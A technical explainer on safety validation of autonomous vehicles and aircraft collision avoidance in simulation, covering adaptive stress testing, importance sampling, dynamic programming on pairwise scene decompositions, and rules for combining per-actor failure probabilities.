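# Splitting disturbances by actor when searching multi-agent simulations for failures

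## Why failure search becomes hard when many actors can be disturbed

Safety validation means finding out how an automated system can fail, and how often, before people depend on it. For cars, aircraft and ships, much of this work happens in simulation, because real trials are dangerous and rarely produce the worst failures. Engineers can prove some small systems safe mathematically. For large ones, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes black-box testing as often the only feasible option. In black-box testing, the tester feeds inputs into a simulation and observes the outcome, without using any knowledge of how the system works internally.

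Many of the inputs that a failure search can disturb are the actions of other cars, pedestrians or aircraft. A search is manageable with one such actor, but with four or ten, the number of ways they can jointly depart from normal behaviour becomes too large to search with any available computing power. One approach is to split the disturbances by actor, search each part separately and combine the results. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from simulated driving and air traffic, in scenes with a few vehicles.

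### A left turn across traffic

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses a scene in which a self-driving car, the ego vehicle, waits at a T-junction to turn left onto a two-lane road. Four other cars, the actors, approach along that road from both sides and have right of way. The ego vehicle's driving policy is the system under test, whose failures the tester wants to find. The simulator is the program that tracks the positions, speeds, lanes and turn signals of all five cars and updates them in steps of 0.18 seconds.

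All five cars follow the same simple driving rules, a standard car-following formula with added logic for giving way. If nothing unusual happens, the ego vehicle lets the other four cars pass and then turns. A disturbance is a random departure from an actor's normal behaviour. At every time step, each car has seven possibilities, including "no disturbance".

| Disturbance to one car | Effect | Probability per time step |
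|---|---|---|
| None | Drives normally | 0.976 |
| Medium slowdown | Acceleration lower by 1.5 m/s² | 0.01 |
| Major slowdown | Acceleration lower by 3 m/s² | 0.001 |
| Medium speed-up | Acceleration higher by 1.5 m/s² | 0.01 |
| Major speed-up | Acceleration higher by 3 m/s² | 0.001 |
| Signal toggles | Turn signal switches on or off | 0.001 |
| Intention toggles | Car changes whether it will turn | 0.001 |

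The researchers had no traffic data from which to set these probabilities, so they simply made stronger disturbances rarer. Every statement about which failures are "likely" in this scene depends on that guess.

The failure set, E, contains every state in which the ego vehicle has hit another car. In one collision the search found, the last car from the left switched on its turn signal and then drove straight. The ego vehicle is programmed to treat a turn signal as a sign that a car will turn off the road, so it began its own turn too early.

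How likely is such a run? Suppose that the disturbances are the only source of chance in the simulator, and that their probabilities depend only on the current state. Then the likelihood of a run τ, which starts in state s₀ and passes through disturbances x₁ to xₙ, is a plain product:

p(τ) = p(x₁ | s₀) × p(x₂ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ₋₁)

The collision with the misleading signal happened after 3.42 seconds, or 19 time steps. If disturbances are drawn independently for each of the four cars at each step, that makes 76 draws. A run of this length with no disturbances has probability 0.976⁷⁶, about 0.16. A run in which one particular car toggles its signal at one particular step, and no other disturbance occurs, has probability 0.001 × 0.976⁷⁵, or roughly 1.6 in 10,000.

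### Any failure, the likeliest failure, or all of them

A tester can ask for three different things here, and methods that do well at one can do badly at another.

The easiest task is to find any run that ends in E, which the literature calls falsification. In traffic this is often too easy to be useful. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so we learn nothing from it about the system under test.

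Searching for the most likely failure, the run in E with the largest p(τ), filters out most such cases. As Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, it also gives an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. This bound applies only to single runs. A thousand different failures, each slightly less likely than the top one, can together pose a far greater danger.

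The most demanding goal is to sample from all failures in proportion to their probability. The target is the distribution over failures,

f(τ) = p(τ) / P(failure) if τ ends in E, and 0 otherwise,

where P(failure) is the total probability of all failing runs. A tester who could draw from f would see common kinds of failure often and rare kinds rarely. Drawing from f would also be the most efficient way to estimate P(failure) itself, the quantity that a regulator is likely to want.

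Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer showed that f can be sampled one step at a time, provided one knows the failure probability v(s): the probability that a run now in state s ends in failure. It equals 1 in a failure state and 0 in a state where the run has ended safely. Anywhere else it is an average over what might happen next,

v(s) = Σ p(x | s) v(s′),

where s′ is the state that disturbance x leads to and the sum runs over all disturbances. The sampling rule then draws each disturbance with probability

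π(x | s) = p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s).

The rule scales a disturbance's natural probability up or down according to how much the disturbance changes the probability of failure. Suppose a false signal has a natural probability of 0.001 and would raise the failure probability to 0.5, while every other disturbance leaves it at 0.0005. Under the rule, the signal comes up about half the time. When the rule's probabilities are multiplied along a run, each v cancels against the next. This leaves p(τ)/v(s₀), the run's natural likelihood divided by P(failure), so whole runs follow f.

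The catch is that v(s) is unknown, and most of the labour in this approach goes into estimating it.

### How adaptive stress testing searches

Adaptive stress testing pursues the second goal, finding the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues developed it on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, in simulated encounters between two and three planes. It treats choosing disturbances as a series of decisions and makes them using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

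1. The simulator resets to the starting state.
2. The search picks a disturbance for the current time step.
3. The simulator applies the disturbance, the system under test responds, and the scene advances by one step. The simulator reports how probable the disturbance was, whether a failure has occurred, and how near the scene came to one.
4. A reward function turns this report into a number, which the search uses to improve its later choices.

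Steps 2 to 4 repeat until a failure or a time limit ends the run, and then the next run begins. The search works without access to the simulator's internals. The ACAS X prototypes came as compiled software with hidden internal state, so in that work the search picked seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of picking disturbances directly. Replaying the same seeds reproduced the same near-collision.

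Lee and colleagues gave the reward three cases:

- if the run ends in failure, a fixed bonus R_E, which is never negative;
- if the run ends without failure, −d, where d is the miss distance (how far the scene stayed from a failure);
- at every other step, log p(x | s), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability.

The search uses the miss distance to tell which of two harmless runs came closer to failure, and without it the search has almost no guidance in its early stages. The reward uses log probabilities because reinforcement learning sums rewards, and summing logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If the gap between the bonus and the miss penalty is wide enough, the search first learns to reach a failure and then works on making that failure more likely.

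In the left-turn scene, one toggled signal carries a penalty of about 6.9 points on this scale, and two medium slowdowns carry about 9.2. If both lead to a collision, the toggled signal ranks as the more likely failure. Any failure that needs several actors to misbehave is at the same disadvantage, because each extra disturbance adds its own penalty. This ranking is correct under the probability model, but it means that a search for the single most likely failure will tend to settle on one that an actor can cause alone, wherever such a failure exists.

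Adaptive stress testing has spread well beyond its first use. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) applies it to a learned system that keeps aircraft apart. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a commercial self-driving truck. In the scene tested, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane, and the disturbance is noise in the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. Ordinary random simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, while adaptive stress testing, after training, produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

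Those collisions were all much alike and not especially likely. Warner and colleagues also tried the method from *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024), which aims to cover the whole distribution over failures by repeatedly retraining a generative model on the runs that came nearest to failure. Only nine of its test runs (3.1%) ended in collision, but these collisions were more varied and far more probable under the noise model. The first method found less likely failures even though its reward favors likely ones. This suggests that its search had stuck on the first pattern that worked, even with noise on the position of only one vehicle.

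### What happens with four actors

A joint disturbance assigns one disturbance, possibly "none", to every actor at the same time step. With seven possibilities for each of four cars, there are 7⁴ = 2,401 joint disturbances per step. With ten cars, there are about 282 million. For four cars, each additional step multiplies the number of possible sequences by 2,401, giving about 5.8 million over two steps and about 10⁶⁴ over 19.

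The sampling rule π needs the failure probability of every state that could come next, which means 2,401 evaluations at each step. The number of states also multiplies with each added car. After rounding positions and speeds to 15 values each, Corso and colleagues had 900 states per car. A computer can tabulate the 810,000 combined states of the ego vehicle and one other car, but not the about 6 × 10¹⁴ for all five.

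A reinforcement learner still has to learn over all the possible disturbances, even though it does not list them. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), the first application of adaptive stress testing to driving, described each pedestrian at a crosswalk by six numbers per step, two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's sensors. With two pedestrians and 100 steps, there are 1,200 numbers to choose.

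Of the 2,401 choices at each step, one disturbs no car, 24 disturb a single car, and the remaining 2,376, or 99%, disturb two or more cars at once. If the cars' disturbances are independent, these 2,376 together have a probability of only about 0.3% per step. The left-turn study left them out by allowing only one car to be disturbed at each step, which cut the choices from 2,401 to 28, and acknowledged that this makes the possible failures less complex. Some failures involving two disturbed cars remain possible, since one car can brake at one step and another at the next. Such sequences are common. Under the natural probabilities, two or more of the four cars are disturbed at some point in nearly half of all 19-step runs.

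A cruder way to make the search easier is to remove actors from the scene. Koren and colleagues warn against this in their account of the formulation, because the rare and important failures may depend on the complexity that the tester removes.

### Splitting by actor, and what independence does not buy

Splitting keeps all the actors but handles them separately. The left-turn study split the scene, solving a small simulation of the ego vehicle with each other car in turn. A search can also split the value estimate, a number for how good or dangerous a state is. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) did this for a car that has to cross a crosswalk, then added a learned correction. A search can split the sampling by drawing each actor's disturbances from a separate proposal distribution, which replaces the natural probabilities during the search. Finally,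 it can split the adversary's policy, the rule for choosing what the disturbed actors do. *WorldOcc* (2026), a traffic simulator, trains a single network for this and runs it separately for every actor it controls.

A lot of current work doesn't split disturbances by actor. In *ScenePilot* (2026), one policy chooses the joint action of all the vehicles around the ego vehicle. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses one policy to steer several hostile ships.

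Even if one driver's sudden braking has no bearing on another's, searching for each driver's dangerous behaviour in isolation can miss failures that require both. Independence is therefore not enough to justify splitting, though it is often given as the reason. A toy problem from Delecki and colleagues shows why. It has two disturbances, x₀ and x₁, drawn independently from the standard bell curve. A failure occurs only if |x₀| and x₁ are both at least 3, which happens about 3.6 times in a million. The distance to failure is 3 − min(|x₀|, x₁). If x₁ is held at its normal value of 0, the distance is exactly 3 whatever the value of x₀. If x₀ is held at 0, no value of x₁ brings the distance below 3. Two separate searches would therefore find no failure and no indication of which direction to look in.

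Independence is a fact about how disturbances arise. Whether a tester can find failures one actor at a time depends on how the system under test responds to them, and a driving policy may well cope with a car that speeds up from the left, cope with a false signal from the right, and crash when it meets both. That would be a coordinated failure, one that needs particular behaviour from two or more actors, whether or not they intend it. (*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a narrower sense, for teams of agents whose choices are incompatible although each looks good to the agent making it.)

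Separate searches can also work well when f does not factor by actor. Suppose that either of two cars can cause a collision by braking. Separate searches will find both failures easily. But among the runs that end in a collision, if one car did not brake, the other must have. The cars' disturbances are therefore dependent in those runs even if their natural probabilities are independent, so f does not factor by actor.

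## Splitting a scene into pairs and solving each pair

A table of v(s) is easy to build for two cars but infeasible for all five cars in the left-turn scene. Corso and colleagues therefore split the scene into four subproblems, each with the ego vehicle and one other car, and solved each for its failure probability.

### What the split keeps and what it deletes

The tool that makes the cut is a decomposition operator, D, which takes the full state and returns one sub-state for each actor:

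D(s) = {s⁽¹⁾, s⁽²⁾, …, s⁽ᵐ⁾}

In the left-turn scene, s is a list of 20 numbers, four for each of the five cars: position along the lane, speed, whether the turn signal is on, and which lane the car is in. The sub-state s⁽ⁱ⁾ keeps only the eight numbers that describe the ego vehicle and car i. The number of possible disturbances also falls, from 2,401 joint disturbances to the seven that can happen to car i. In their survey, Corso and colleagues define D in this general form and note that it suits any simulation whose components can run individually.

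The survey describes the components as independent, but they are not strictly so, because the ego vehicle appears in every one. This matters because of how the ego vehicle decides when to turn. While it waits, it uses the other cars' current speeds to predict when each will enter and leave the junction, and it brakes if any of them would be there when it crosses. In the full scene, any one approaching car can make it brake, whereas in a pair subproblem only car i can.

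Suppose one car is close on the right and another is far off on the left. In the full scene, the ego vehicle waits for the near car, and by then the far one has arrived. In the subproblem with only the far car, the ego vehicle sets off at once and clears the junction before that car arrives. The search reads each pair's value at the cars' actual positions, so the starting point is right at every step, but the value forecasts a future without the other three cars.

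The actors also behave differently. Each car follows the one ahead of it and slows when the gap closes. If D deletes the leading car, the follower accelerates freely towards its desired speed of 29 m/s. A chain of braking that would have reached the junction in the full scene then never starts.

### Working backward from the collisions

With 900 states per car, the table for a pair has 810,000 entries. At eight bytes per entry, four of these tables take up 26 megabytes. A joint table for all five cars would have about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ entries and take up 4.7 million gigabytes. Each additional car adds one table to the split version and multiplies the size of the joint table by 900.

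The solver uses a form of dynamic programming to fill a pair's table with the recursion v(s) = Σ p(x | s) v(s′), where v is fixed at 1 for collisions and 0 for safe endings. Every entry outside the collision states can start at zero. In each sweep, the solver visits all 810,000 states, simulates one time step under each of the seven disturbances, and replaces the old entry with the average given by the recursion. After one sweep, a non-collision state has a positive value only if some disturbance causes a collision in the next step. After k sweeps, the entry for s is the probability of a collision within k steps, apart from errors due to the grid. Nineteen sweeps cover 3.42 seconds, the length of the five-car collision with the misleading turn signal.

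Corso and colleagues see this as the main advantage over methods that run the simulator forward from the start in search of a collision. The solver works backward from collisions to what leads to them, so finding a rare failure takes no more computation than finding a common one. They credit a 2010 study of conflicts between aircraft with an earlier use of dynamic programming to estimate failure probabilities.

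### Why the sampling rule gives failures their true proportions

Once v is known, the search can apply the sampling rule π(x | s) = p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s). By Bayes' rule, the probability of x given that the run later fails is the natural probability of x, times the probability of failing after x, divided by the probability of failing from s.

Take a state in which one disturbance has a natural probability of 0.01 and leads to a state with v = 0.5. Everything else that might happen leads to states with v = 0.001. Then

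v(s) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599,

and the rule picks the dangerous disturbance with probability 0.005 / 0.00599, or about 83% of the time. In the remaining 17%, the run goes on as usual and fails in some other way later.

The proof that whole runs follow f writes out how the v terms cancel along a run τ from s₀ to sₙ:

π(x₁ | s₀) × … × π(xₙ | sₙ₋₁) = p(τ) × v(s₁)/v(s₀) × v(s₂)/v(s₁) × … × v(sₙ)/v(sₙ₋₁) = p(τ) × v(sₙ)/v(s₀).

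If the run ends safely, v(sₙ) = 0, so the rule never produces it. If it ends in a collision, v(sₙ) = 1, which leaves p(τ)/v(s₀) = f(τ). This holds for a fixed starting state, provided every run eventually ends.

Probability theorists knew the rule long before anyone used it to test cars. *Efficient importance sampling for binary contingency tables* (2009), which concerns a counting problem in statistics, calls it Doob's h-transform and cites a 1957 work by Doob. *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) describes the transformed process as the original process conditioned on reaching the target set, which matches the Bayesian reading above.

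The rule matters in these papers because it is the ideal way to estimate a small probability. Importance sampling means drawing from a proposal distribution and multiplying each result by a weight, its natural probability divided by its probability under the proposal. In the example, the dangerous disturbance has weight 0.01/0.835, about 0.012, and its branch contributes 0.012 × 0.5 = 0.006. The other branch has weight 0.99/0.165, about 6, and contributes 6 × 0.001 = 0.006. Both contributions equal v(s), so the estimate has no sampling error. But a tester can only approximate the ideal distribution because, as *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) points out for the general case, it depends on the quantity being estimated.

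Suppose the table gives v = 0.05 for the dangerous state when the true value is 0.5. The entries no longer agree with one another, so the search has to divide by the sum of p(x | s) v(s′) over all disturbances. It then picks the disturbance about a third of the time, when it should pick it five times in six. It still finds the failure, and the weights can still correct the estimate, but this takes more runs. An entry of zero is much worse, because the search then never tries the disturbance. Its estimate is 0.00099, six times too low, and nothing in the results shows that anything is missing. A pair table can contain false zeros for the full scene wherever a collision needs a third car.

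### The two assumptions behind the proof

The proof relies on the Markov assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state. Without it, v would not be a function of s. The ego vehicle in this scene satisfies the assumption because its rule uses only the current positions, speeds and signals. A real driving system that tracks objects over many camera frames has a memory, which the state would have to include. The state would also have to include anything hidden in the other drivers. One of the seven disturbances toggles a car's intention to turn, but the four numbers per car include no separate entry for intention. Presumably the lane number encodes it, since otherwise the table would give the same value to two situations with different futures.

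A time limit causes a similar problem. If a run stops after 20 seconds whatever happens, the chance of a collision depends on the time left, so the state should include the time. The general formula in *Sampling rare trajectories using stochastic bridges* (2021) handles this by letting the function h, which corresponds to v, vary with time.

The other assumption is that the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the current state and the disturbance together fix the next state. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, say this assumption is common in safety testing but need not hold in general. When it fails, the search can choose the disturbance but not its outcome, as when a coin flip decides whether the disturbance leads to a collision, and the terms in the proof no longer cancel.

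The best proposal also changes when the outcome stays random after the tester has chosen the disturbance. In their survey, Corso and colleagues report a result by Uesato and others for this case. To estimate the failure probability with the least error, the tester should weight each disturbance by the square root of its failure probability. If the tester controlled nothing after the current step in the example above, the dangerous disturbance should come up about 18% of the time, down from 83%.

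One fix is to count every random draw in the simulator as part of the disturbance. This restores determinism, but it enlarges the set of disturbances that the split was meant to shrink.

### The two-car experiment

Corso and colleagues first tried the solver on a scene with the ego vehicle and one other car, over a range of starting positions and speeds. The other car had the same seven disturbances, with the same probabilities, as each actor in the five-car scene. In a typical undisturbed run, the ego vehicle correctly predicts that it can cross before the other car arrives, and turns. In the failure the paper illustrates, the other car speeds up early. The ego vehicle's forecast does not account for this, and the two collide after 1.8 seconds.

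They compared the solver's sampling rule with three other ways of drawing disturbances. Plain Monte Carlo sampling uses the natural probabilities, uniform sampling makes all seven disturbances equally likely, and the third baseline uses probabilities tuned by the cross-entropy method. Each failure rate comes from 1,000 runs, and each log-likelihood from 100 failing runs.

| Method | Share of runs that fail | Mean log-likelihood of failing runs |
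|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.008 ± 0.003 | −0.311 ± 0.029 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.009 ± 0.003 | −0.452 ± 0.038 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.050 ± 0.007 | −5.291 ± 0.065 |
| Dynamic programming | 0.167 ± 0.012 | −0.656 ± 0.021 |

The log-likelihoods look like averages per time step. If all seven disturbances come up equally often, their mean log probability is −5.27, almost exactly the figure for uniform sampling. If the figures are per-step averages, a typical ten-step failure from uniform sampling is more than 10²¹ times less likely than a typical one from plain sampling. Such failures are real collisions, but a driver does something strange at nearly every step.

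Dynamic programming found failures about 21 times as often as plain sampling. That ratio is uncertain because plain sampling found only eight failures in 1,000 runs (a rate of 0.008), and the data are consistent with a ratio anywhere from about ten to fifty. Even a tenfold increase would be a large gain, and the failures stayed fairly plausible.

Still, five runs in six ended safely, although the proof implies that with an exact v every run should end in a collision if one is possible. The paper does not explain the gap, but errors from the grid are an obvious possible cause. A collision may also have been impossible from some starting positions, whatever the disturbances.

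Average log-likelihood provides a second check, because failing runs from plain sampling are true samples from the distribution over failures, and an exact rule applied to one starting state would match their average. The solver's failures averaged −0.656 per step and those from plain sampling averaged −0.311, which makes a typical ten-step failure from the solver about thirty times less likely. Some of this difference may come from the range of starting states. Plain sampling fails mostly from dangerous starts, while the solver's rule also pushes towards a collision from safe starts, where only unlikely disturbances can cause one. Drawing the starting state in proportion to its failure probability would correct for that.

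The failure rates also leave out the computation needed to build the table. Simulating seven disturbances from each of 810,000 states takes about 5.7 million time steps. Plain sampling could use those steps for about 280,000 runs of twenty steps each, and at a failure rate of 0.008, about 2,300 of those runs would fail. So for two cars that collide this often, plain sampling takes less computation to collect failures. The table is worth building when failures are much rarer, or when the tester wants to reuse it from many starting points, which Corso and colleagues list among its benefits.

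With one actor, the pair is the whole scene, so the decomposition operator deletes nothing and this experiment tests only the solver. The evidence on the split comes from the five-car experiment, which also used a learned correction.

### What the grid costs

The grid is coarse, with fifteen values each for position and speed. If the speeds run evenly from 0 to 29 m/s, neighbouring values are about 2 m/s apart. A medium speed-up lasting one 0.18-second step changes a car's speed by 0.27 m/s, roughly an eighth of that gap. If the solver rounded each new state to the nearest grid point, the disturbance would disappear.

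The solver therefore uses local approximation, which estimates the value of a state between grid points from the values at the surrounding points. The textbook chapter *Approximate Value Functions* describes the general procedure, which is to update the values at a finite set of states and then fit a function to them to estimate the values everywhere else.

With linear interpolation, a car that should gain 0.27 m/s behaves in the table like a car that has a 13% chance of gaining 2 m/s and otherwise gains nothing. This keeps the average gain correct but adds random variation. After ten medium speed-ups in a row, the real car is 2.7 m/s faster, while the car in the table has a one in four chance of not having sped up at all. Near the boundary between a collision and a near miss, this blurring gives some safe states a positive failure probability and makes some dangerous states look safer than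 they are.

A finer grid reduces the blur. Doubling the number of positions and speeds for both cars multiplies the table by 16, to about 13 million entries, which is still manageable. Adding a third car at the original resolution gives 729 million entries and 49 joint disturbances, so the table would take up about six gigabytes and a single sweep would need 36 billion simulated steps. With a fourth car, the table grows to five terabytes. Corso and colleagues describe grids for more than two vehicles as intractable, but whether that is true for three depends mostly on how fast the simulator runs.

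### What the simulator has to allow

To build the table, a program must be able to place both cars in any of the 810,000 arrangements and run the simulator for one step from there. To use the sampling rule, it must read the state at every step, work out where each disturbance would lead, and look up v for the result. The program therefore needs access to the simulator's internals, but it can treat the ego vehicle's software as a black box.

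Many simulators don't allow this kind of access. Some can only start a run from the beginning, which Corso and colleagues give as a reason to learn from complete runs instead. High-fidelity simulators are large software projects, and the survey by Corso and colleagues notes that even reading their true state after each step can be difficult. The survey describes a version of adaptive stress testing that avoids this problem with a recurrent neural network, which takes the starting state and the disturbances applied so far and builds its own substitute for the simulator's state. Dynamic programming can't use this workaround because it needs the states themselves.

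Later work from the same Stanford group drops the grid. The 2022 method trains a neural network to propose disturbances for a given state, using complete runs and reinforcement learning updates. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) instead keeps a set of runs, draws new ones from the network, and accepts or rejects each new run according to its weight. It then refits the network to the runs it has kept. Runs that come close to failing get a small weight, so they can guide the search before it finds its first failure.

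They tested both methods on a pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, an aircraft avoiding an intruder, and a system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. The true failure probabilities were between two and seven in 100,000. With 50,000 runs per trial, the 2024 method's estimates were off by 6% to 18% on average, compared with 28% to 81% for plain Monte Carlo. The 2022 method did worse than plain Monte Carlo on every problem except the pendulum. For the two aircraft systems, its estimates averaged about a tenth of the true value, so it was missing most of the failures.

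The F-16 problem has 13 state variables, and a grid with 15 values for each would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries, more than the five-car scene needs. A trained network can therefore replace the table in problems where a grid would be too large. But Delecki and colleagues did not test the method on a scene where several actors can be disturbed at once. The crosswalk problem has one pedestrian, the collision-avoidance problem has one intruder, and the other two problems involve no other actor.

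## Combining the pair results with a fixed rule

For every state of the left-turn scene, the four pair tables give four failure probabilities, one for each car that might hit the ego vehicle. The sampling rule needs the probability of a collision with any of these cars, so a combining rule turns the four values into one estimate. The simplest rules are fixed formulas, such as a sum or a maximum. The technique comes from research on choosing actions, where it is called utility fusion and the values measure how desirable an action is.

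### Q-decomposition and selfish values

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built one complex agent out of several simple subagents. Each subagent has its own reward function and learns a Q-value for every action, meaning the total future reward expected after that action. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the largest sum.

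Whether this works depends on how the subagents account for later actions. With Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, each subagent values an action as if it would choose all the later actions itself. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* calls these values "selfish". With Sarsa, another standard algorithm, each subagent values an action by what actually follows, which here is decided by the arbitrator. Russell and Zimdars showed that the whole agent reaches the best overall policy if the subagents use Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning.

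*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of the damage. An agent can collect reward A, collect reward B, or wait, and collecting either reward ends the run. One subagent counts only reward A and the other counts only reward B. Let both rewards be worth 1, and let each step of delay multiply a reward by 0.9. Each subagent values waiting at 0.9, because it assumes the agent will collect its reward on the next step. Waiting therefore scores 1.8 in total, while collecting either reward scores 1, so the arbitrator waits at every step and never collects anything. Under Sarsa, the subagents would learn that waiting only leads to more waiting, and the value they assign to waiting would fall.

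The sum can only err by being too high. If each subagent picks its own best future, the total value of those futures is at least as high as that of any single future they could all share, and it is higher wherever the subagents disagree.

*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections* includes a case with ten fishing boats that share one breeding stock. The researchers solved the problem for a single boat and then chose quotas by adding up the single-boat values. This scored 12.62, only slightly more than the 12.47 from letting every boat take 30% of the fish in its region each season. The single-boat solution does not account for the other nine boats.

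### The same idea in aircraft collision avoidance

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, applied utility fusion to aircraft that meet more than one intruder. They already had a table of the expected cost of each advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", for a single intruder. A table for two intruders would have needed at least a hundred times more memory, so they looked up each intruder separately in that table and combined the costs.

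These costs are also selfish, because each one is the expected cost of following an advisory for one step and then following the best advice for that intruder alone. Suppose one intruder is above and another is below. Waiting has a low cost for the upper intruder because the pilot can still descend, and a low cost for the lower one because the pilot can still climb, but the pilot cannot do both. *Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011) notes that a manoeuvre that resolves one conflict may create another. Satellite operators face a similar problem. According to *Collision Avoidance Maneuvers Optimization in the Presence of Multiple Encounters* (2024), an earlier method that minimised the collision probability of each encounter separately produced a higher total probability.

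Instead of combining costs, a system can combine recommendations. TCAS, the system that large airliners must carry, works out an advisory for each intruder and reconciles the advisories with hand-written rules. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos show how a very simple rule, which follows the advisory for the nearest intruder, can go wrong. If the nearest intruder is slightly above, the pilot would receive an advisory to descend, even if a second intruder is just below. The costs contain more information than the advisories because they also show how bad each alternative would be.

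They tested two fixed rules, the sum of the costs and the largest cost. Under either rule, the system picks the advisory with the lowest combined cost. They simulated 500,000 encounters in which one equipped aircraft met two aircraft without a collision-avoidance system. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With perfect sensors, the results were as follows.

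| Method | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cost | 11.4 | 60.7% |
| Sum of costs | 15.4 | 54.6% |
| TCAS | 29.4 | 74.7% |

The order was the same with realistic sensor noise. But the sum also alerted less often, so these figures don't show which rule is safer at an equal alert rate.

Adding the costs produces fewer alerts than taking the largest, because the sum counts the cost of alerting once for every intruder. In one simulated encounter, the first intruder's costs were 0.00595 for "descend" and 0.00601 for no advisory. The second intruder was flying away and posed no threat, and its costs were 0.001 for "descend" and 0 for no advisory. The system issued "descend" because its largest cost was lower than that of no advisory. The sums are 0.00695 for "descend" and 0.00601 for no advisory, so under the sum rule the second intruder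 would have prevented the alert at that moment.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also describe a hybrid that adds up the collision costs but counts only the largest alerting cost. A failure probability includes no alerting cost, so the main objection to summing costs for aircraft doesn't apply when a tester adds up failure probabilities.

ACAS X currently uses the largest-cost rule, expressed in utilities (higher is better) instead of costs. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a max-min rule. For each possible manoeuvre, the system finds the lowest expected utility over all intruders, then picks the manoeuvre with the highest such value. If two intruders are equally far away on opposite sides, turning left and turning right may be equally bad, and the system selects no manoeuvre. If the intruder on the left is farther away, the system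 turns left. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses the same rule as its starting point for crowded airspace, citing the rule's better safety record in earlier studies. ACAS X also has a separate mechanism for coordinating advisories between pairs of aircraft, which Lee and colleagues linked to some near-collisions among three aircraft.

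### Four rules for failure probabilities

Let v₁, v₂, …, vₘ be the failure probabilities for m actors. The four obvious combining rules are:

- the sum, v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ;
- the maximum, the largest of the values;
- the minimum, the smallest of the values;
- the product rule, 1 − ∏(1 − vᵢ), which multiplies together the chances of missing each actor and subtracts the result from 1.

For v₁ = 0.1 and v₂ = 0.2, the sum is 0.3, the maximum is 0.2 and the minimum is 0.1. The product rule gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28.

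To see when each rule is right, we first assume that vᵢ is the true probability of hitting actor i in the full scene, with all other actors present. We also assume that a run can continue after a collision, so the ego vehicle can hit two actors in the same run.

The sum is exact if no run contains two collisions. The product rule is exact if the collisions are statistically independent. The maximum is exact if every run with a collision includes one with the most dangerous actor, which might be nearly true of two cars driving bumper to bumper. The minimum is too low unless the collisions with every actor occur in the same runs, in which case all the values are equal and the minimum is exact.

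Two of these rules are also bounds. A run that hits actor i is a run that hits somebody, so the probability of hitting anyone is at least vᵢ. This holds for every actor, so the probability is at least the maximum. The sum counts every failing run at least once, and it counts a run with two collisions twice, so the probability is at most the sum:

max vᵢ ≤ P(hitting anyone) ≤ Σ vᵢ.

In the example, the answer must lie between 0.2 and 0.3. The sum is at most m times the maximum, so with four cars the two bounds differ by at most a factor of four. When failures are rare, the product rule nearly equals the sum. For four cars with a value of 0.001 each, the sum is 0.004 and the product rule gives 0.003994.

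In the left-turn scene, a run stops at the first collision, so the true values add up unless the ego vehicle hits two cars in the same time step. This resembles Russell and Zimdars's result for Sarsa. A failure probability is an average over what happens in the simulator, so it avoids the optimism of Q-learning, where each subagent's estimate assumes that future actions will maximize that subagent's own reward. The sum would therefore be exact if each vᵢ came from the full scene.

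The pair tables don't contain those values, though, and the solver would need the state of all five cars to compute them. Laroche and colleagues note the same limit in the original theory, since Russell and Zimdars's analysis did not allow subagents to train on only their own part of the state.

### Pair values can break both bounds

A pair value is the probability that the ego vehicle would hit car i if car i were the only other car on the road. Combining the pair values sometimes gives nearly the true value. Suppose the ego vehicle meets car 1 at one junction and car 2 at the next, and nothing at the first junction affects the second except that a collision ends the run. If the pair values are 0.1 and 0.2, the ego vehicle hits car 1 in 10% of runs. It hits car 2 in 20% of the remaining 90%, which adds 18%. The total is 28%, which the product rule gives exactly. The sum gives 30% because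 the pair value for car 2 doesn't account for the chance that the run has already ended.

At a single junction, the cars affect one another through the ego vehicle's decisions, so the true probability can fall outside both bounds.

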